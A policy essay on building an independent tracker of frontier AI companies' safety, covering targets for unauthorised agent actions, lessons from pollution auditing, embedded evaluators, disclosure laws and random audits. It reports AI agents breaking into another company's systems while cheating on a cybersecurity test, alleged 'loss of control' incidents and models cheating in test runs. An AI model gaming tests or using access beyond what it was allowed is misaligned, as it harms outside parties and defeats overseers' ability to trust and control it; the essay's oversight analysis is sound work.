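The rate of unauthorised actions is not yet a suitable target. A company could miss a target of 0.5 per 10,000 because it bought a better monitor, or meet it by widening its agents' permissions. Targets for coverage and detection would be safer. A regulator could require companies to monitor 99 per cent of sensitive tasks by June and to catch 90 per cent of violations planted by outsiders. A company could still tune its monitor to recognise the planted cases, but it would struggle to meet both targets without watching its agents more closely. The violation rate would remain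 public, and a target for it might become reasonable after a year or two of stable detection.

Some rare events need a rule instead of a target. One severity 4 incident is too little data to estimate a rate, but it justifies suspending the permission that made it possible until someone finds the cause.

Indicators of pace are better suited to triggers than to caps. If a government capped the share of research that AI may lead, companies could comply by relabelling AI-led work as human-led. A trigger would only require a review, for example of whether safeguards are keeping up. But Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and a review that could end in restrictions would give them the same reason to do so. The trigger should therefore depend on several measurements that a company can't easily adjust together, such as an outsider's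 tests of AI on long tasks, a confidential staff survey and the share of computing power that goes to the company's own AI agents.

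## Checking the data and keeping the tracker honest

A company has to record unauthorised actions, classify them and release a total. Somebody then has to check the total, and the tracker's operator has to publish it. Someone could distort the number at any of these steps. Environmental regulators have faced the same problem for decades, and their experience is the best evidence that checking works.

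### Air pollution readings in China

In the 2000s, Chinese cities reported a daily index of their own air pollution. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day", and local officials were under pressure to have many of them. In *'Effortless Perfection'*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) examined the reports from 2001 to 2010. In about half of the cities, the figures for PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, had a suspicious break at the blue-sky limit, like the one in some English ambulance services' response times. The suspicious reports tended to come on days when manipulation would have been hardest to notice.

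A break like this suggests that officials altered some figures, but it doesn't show what the true figures were. Better evidence came when China replaced the old system with automatic monitors. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings just before and after each switch, when the air should have been much the same. Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution (0.35 / 1.35 ≈ 0.26).

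New instruments might read higher for innocent reasons, but that wouldn't easily explain why readings jumped more in poorer and more polluted cities. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the old figures had probably led some of them to protect themselves too little.

### Honest auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some readings.

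Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
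4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system, where nobody expected them. They found that 29 per cent of audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut such false reports by 80 per cent. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

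Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Gujarat's problem was therefore mainly its incentives, not a shortage of people capable of honest work.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. About 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, even though the regulator could close them for it. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished bad results, and AI trackers mostly lack one. The trial is therefore better evidence that a tracker can get honest figures than that those figures will improve companies' behaviour.

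### Where an AI figure can go wrong

| Step | Who could distort the figure | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's action enters a log | Engineers who leave risky tasks unmonitored | Planted violations and published figures for coverage |
| Staff classify the action | Staff who call a serious incident minor | An outsider who grades a random sample again |
| The company releases a total | Managers who choose a flattering period or model version | Definitions, dates and tests registered in advance |
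| An auditor checks the total | An auditor who wants another contract | Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks |
| The tracker publishes it | An operator who needs the company's money or cooperation | Published scoring rules and a log of every change |

Gujarat's reforms dealt with the auditor and would do less about the earlier steps, because an engineer can measure a plant's smoke again ten days later, but an AI agent's unauthorised action happens once, on the company's computers. If the company didn't log it, the auditor may find nothing. The Chinese solution would be to send agents' logs automatically to an outsider before the company's staff could edit them. This would be very effective against tampering, but the logs would contain many trade secrets and customers' files. Instead, the company could keep each log and send the outsider only a digital fingerprint of it. An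 auditor who later asked for the log could use the fingerprint to tell whether anyone had altered it.

### How much an audit can promise

An auditor who reads only the documents a company selects can give much less assurance than one who can search the company's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart.

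| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly examines particular systems and relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
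| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only the highest level of audit rules out serious deception, and nobody can yet provide it. Lower-level audits can still find mistakes and make lying harder. But if a tracker labels a number "independently audited" without giving the level, readers will trust the number too much.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An accurate audit of a model's safeguards could be wrong within days if the company replaces a filter. They recommend combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly. Several of the people who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, although it counts in their favour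 that they admit the strongest audits aren't feasible.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, on the developer's terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report (METR, 2026). Testing a finished model is also too late to catch some dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final tests could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development.

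In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. By December they had announced these arrangements:

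| Company | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess the company's risks and practices | Six people with employee-like access, who can publish without approval |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Review the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Test models and their safeguards | Early stage, with more limited access than METR and direct payment from Anthropic |
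| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine control over them | Six people for four months, who can publicly explain the limits of their work |
| OpenAI | METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Review the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
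| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Analyse models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest on paper. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

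OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

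In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because the main reason to put evaluators inside a company is to find problems it doesn't want found, and an evaluator who can talk only to approved staff will have trouble doing that.

Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to volunteer information.

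These arrangements will produce reports on different subjects at different times, so they don't amount to a tracker, and readers won't be able to use them to rank the two companies. But evaluators who are already inside the companies could check a tracker's figures with little extra work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims, and a published rate of unauthorised actions is such a claim. The evaluators could grade a random sample of tasks each month and publish how often they agreed with the company.

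### What the law makes public

New laws require developers to report some of what a tracker would want, but much of it goes only to regulators.

| Law or code | What the public sees | What only regulators see |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce risk | Full frameworks and their updates, full model reports and reports of serious incidents |
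| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, and a report with each new frontier model | Individual incident reports, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Individual incident reports |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. California will publish yearly incident totals from 2027, but it won't name the companies.

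Regulators may learn of far more incidents than the public does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and OpenAI may dispute what counts as an incident, but the public could not have arrived at such a number from the companies' announcements.

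The laws are also weaker than they look on changes to safety frameworks. In California, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Zhu points out that a developer can explain why it changed the framework without describing what changed. A company could therefore drop a promise and never mention it in the justification. Zhu recommends also requiring a list of changes.

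A list of changes is hard to check if the old versions disappear. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, lists the changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers had replaced a file with different text at the same web address or under the same version number. A tracker should therefore save a dated copy of every document it relies on.

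Companies could fill much of the gap by publishing the number and severity of the incidents they report to regulators, since they already have to collect the data.

### Secret questions and their costs

Keeping a held-out test secret prevents outsiders from judging whether its questions are any good. The secrecy also weakens each time someone tests a closed model, because the tester has to send the questions to the developer's computers, where the company could record them. A contract can forbid recording, but a tester would struggle to detect a breach.

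The usual answer is to replace some questions in every edition. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the tester has to run older models on them as well. Suppose last year's model scored 80 on the old questions and 74 on the new ones, and this year's model scores 78 on the new ones. This year's model is four points better on the same questions, although comparing its 78 with last year's 80 would suggest a decline. The tester therefore has to pay both to write new questions and to retest older models, and rotation works only if developers keep those models available.

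Gasser and colleagues accept that secret and changing tests are necessary but call them a partial fix, because developers will adapt to the new tests too. That is true, but delaying this adaptation has some value. If a test stays informative for a year and its replacement is ready by then, the tracker can keep going.

Developers and testers should also register their tests in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. They would record the model version, the test, the number of attempts and the scoring rule before seeing any results. If a company registers eight tests and publishes seven results, anyone can ask about the eighth. Registration would make it much harder to publish only the best of many private attempts, though a company could still run the test privately before registering it. It also makes it harder to follow up on unexpected results, so testers should be free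 to run unplanned tests as long as they label the results that way.

### What random audits can catch

Suppose a company submits 100 incident records, of which five are false, and an auditor checks ten at random. The chance that all ten are honest is 95/100 for the first record, 94/99 for the next and so on, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91) ≈ 0.42

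| Records checked out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one of the five false ones |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 45 | 95% |

A 42 per cent chance of detection adds up over repeated audits. If the company files another 100 records each month and falsifies five of them, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of escaping detection for six months (0.58^6 ≈ 0.04). Large companies are also easier to audit than the table suggests. If 5 per cent of a million records are false, checking 59 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The auditor has to check many more when false records are rare. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the auditor needs to check about 30,000 for the same chance of finding one.

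These figures assume that the auditor recognises any false record they examine and that the company doesn't know which records the auditor will pick. In Gujarat, auditors knew that engineers would repeat a fifth of their readings, but not which ones. A false record should also lead to a wider audit, because one false record among ten could be a typing error or a sign of many more. If a company only has to correct the false records that are found, it loses nothing by submitting them.

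### Changing and retiring indicators

A tracker will make mistakes, and companies will complain, sometimes with good reason. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. For two weeks before publication, the operator could let each company review the evidence about it, but not see its rank. The operator could then publish every correction the company requested and note whether it was accepted. A log like that would have made it much harder for World Bank staff to alter China's data after officials complained. When the operator changes a published figure, the old figure should stay visible, with the date of the change and the reason for it.

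Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation to carry a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still works. They list several signs that a test is wearing out:

- Scores suddenly approach the maximum.
- The best models become hard to tell apart.
- Scores improve but results in the real world do not.
- Test questions turn up in training data.

A tracker could turn these signs into rules before it publishes any scores. For example, it might stop ranking models on a test when five of the nine companies score above 95 per cent, or when scores on public questions exceed those on secret ones by ten points in two consecutive editions. Without rules set in advance, dropping a test will look like a favour to the companies that did badly on it, since they will be the keenest to see it go.

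Retiring a test interrupts the record used to compare results over time, so the tracker should include both the old test and its replacement for at least one edition. Some tests are worth keeping even after every company passes them. A test of whether models refuse to help make a nerve agent no longer separates the companies once every model refuses, but the public would want to know if a new model failed it.

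If an automatic sunset clause removes any indicator that nobody has revalidated, a company can get rid of an indicator it dislikes by delaying access to the data needed for revalidation. Gasser and colleagues do not address this weakness. Instead of removing the indicator, the tracker should mark its score as "no longer verified" and name the company that withheld the data.

### Who pays

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Its arrangement with Accenture may not fully meet that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it still benefits when customers trust Anthropic's products. In an open letter, a group of evaluators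 argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Donors can help avoid this conflict. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If an audit cost $5 million per company per year, a similar sum would pay for auditing nine companies for about 19 months. But donors can lose interest or have their own views about AI, and a tracker that depends on one person's enthusiasm may end as AI Lab Watch did.

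A compulsory levy on frontier developers would be more dependable. As in Gujarat, the money would go into a common fund that chose and paid the auditors, so a company couldn't reward an auditor for being lenient. The levy would almost certainly need a law, because a company that was free to stop contributing could use that threat to influence the fund.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the trial. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer in depth, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so random assignment would often pick an auditor with existing ties to the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, imposing waiting periods on people who move between companies and auditors, and setting up an official body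 to audit the auditors. Training more auditors would help at least as much, but it will take years.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Companies have good reasons to keep some things private. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would help someone who wanted to misuse it, and figures on computing power could help a competitor. But the same information may be essential for judging the risk.

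The best compromise is to let auditors see more than the public does and have them say whether the hidden part matters. METR, an outside reviewer, has already done this with one of Anthropic's risk reports. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public text, along with a draft of an internal review.

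A sensible rule for a tracker would let a company hide the details behind a score but not the score itself. A buyer or a legislator can learn a good deal from "Model A gave substantial help with two of six steps towards a biological weapon" without being told what the steps are. Similarly, SB 53 requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

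Auditors who hold secrets also become targets for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A tracker that stored detailed logs from nine companies would be a much more attractive target, so auditors should examine the most sensitive material on each company's premises and take away only their conclusions.

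### One tracker or many

A central body could impose one definition of an incident, negotiate access once and publish comparable figures. But companies would need to lobby only one organisation, and its blind spots would affect the whole tracker. If the body belonged to a government, political pressure could replace commercial pressure.

Many independent measurers would be harder to capture than one, particularly if they had different sources of income. Gasser and colleagues recommend using evaluators with different incentives for this reason. Independent measurers would also notice different things. A psychiatrist is more likely than a programmer to design a realistic test of how a chatbot treats a suicidal user. As with today's trackers, though, companies could advertise whichever result made them look best.

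Shared public infrastructure could make different measurers' work easier to compare. Measurers would publish their test scenarios, scoring rules and transcripts in a common format, so that others could repeat a test on a new model, challenge a judgment or count a behaviour that the original tester overlooked. But developers can train on published material. Measurers could therefore publish each set of questions only after retiring it, which would delay outside criticism but not prevent it.

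The two models work best together. A small central body should keep the definitions, the register of tests and the common fund, and assign auditors to companies. It should not run the tests, because it would then have to defend its own results. Independent groups could run them, with at least two measuring each important indicator. If one group finds that a model cheats in 4 per cent of runs and another finds 40 per cent, the tracker should publish both figures rather than their average, and pay someone to find out why they differ.

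Gasser and colleagues would go further and judge oversight mainly by its procedures, such as who takes part in decisions and what counts as evidence of harm, instead of by fixed numbers. Under their approach, people would notice a failing indicator sooner. But if the measures are always open to revision, readers can't tell whether a company has improved, and the companies with the most staff will dominate the discussions. An outside panel that takes no money from the companies could review the indicators on a fixed date each year, which would keep most of the benefit of the approach. The panel could also test the tracker by slipping false records into the data and publishing how many the auditors caught.
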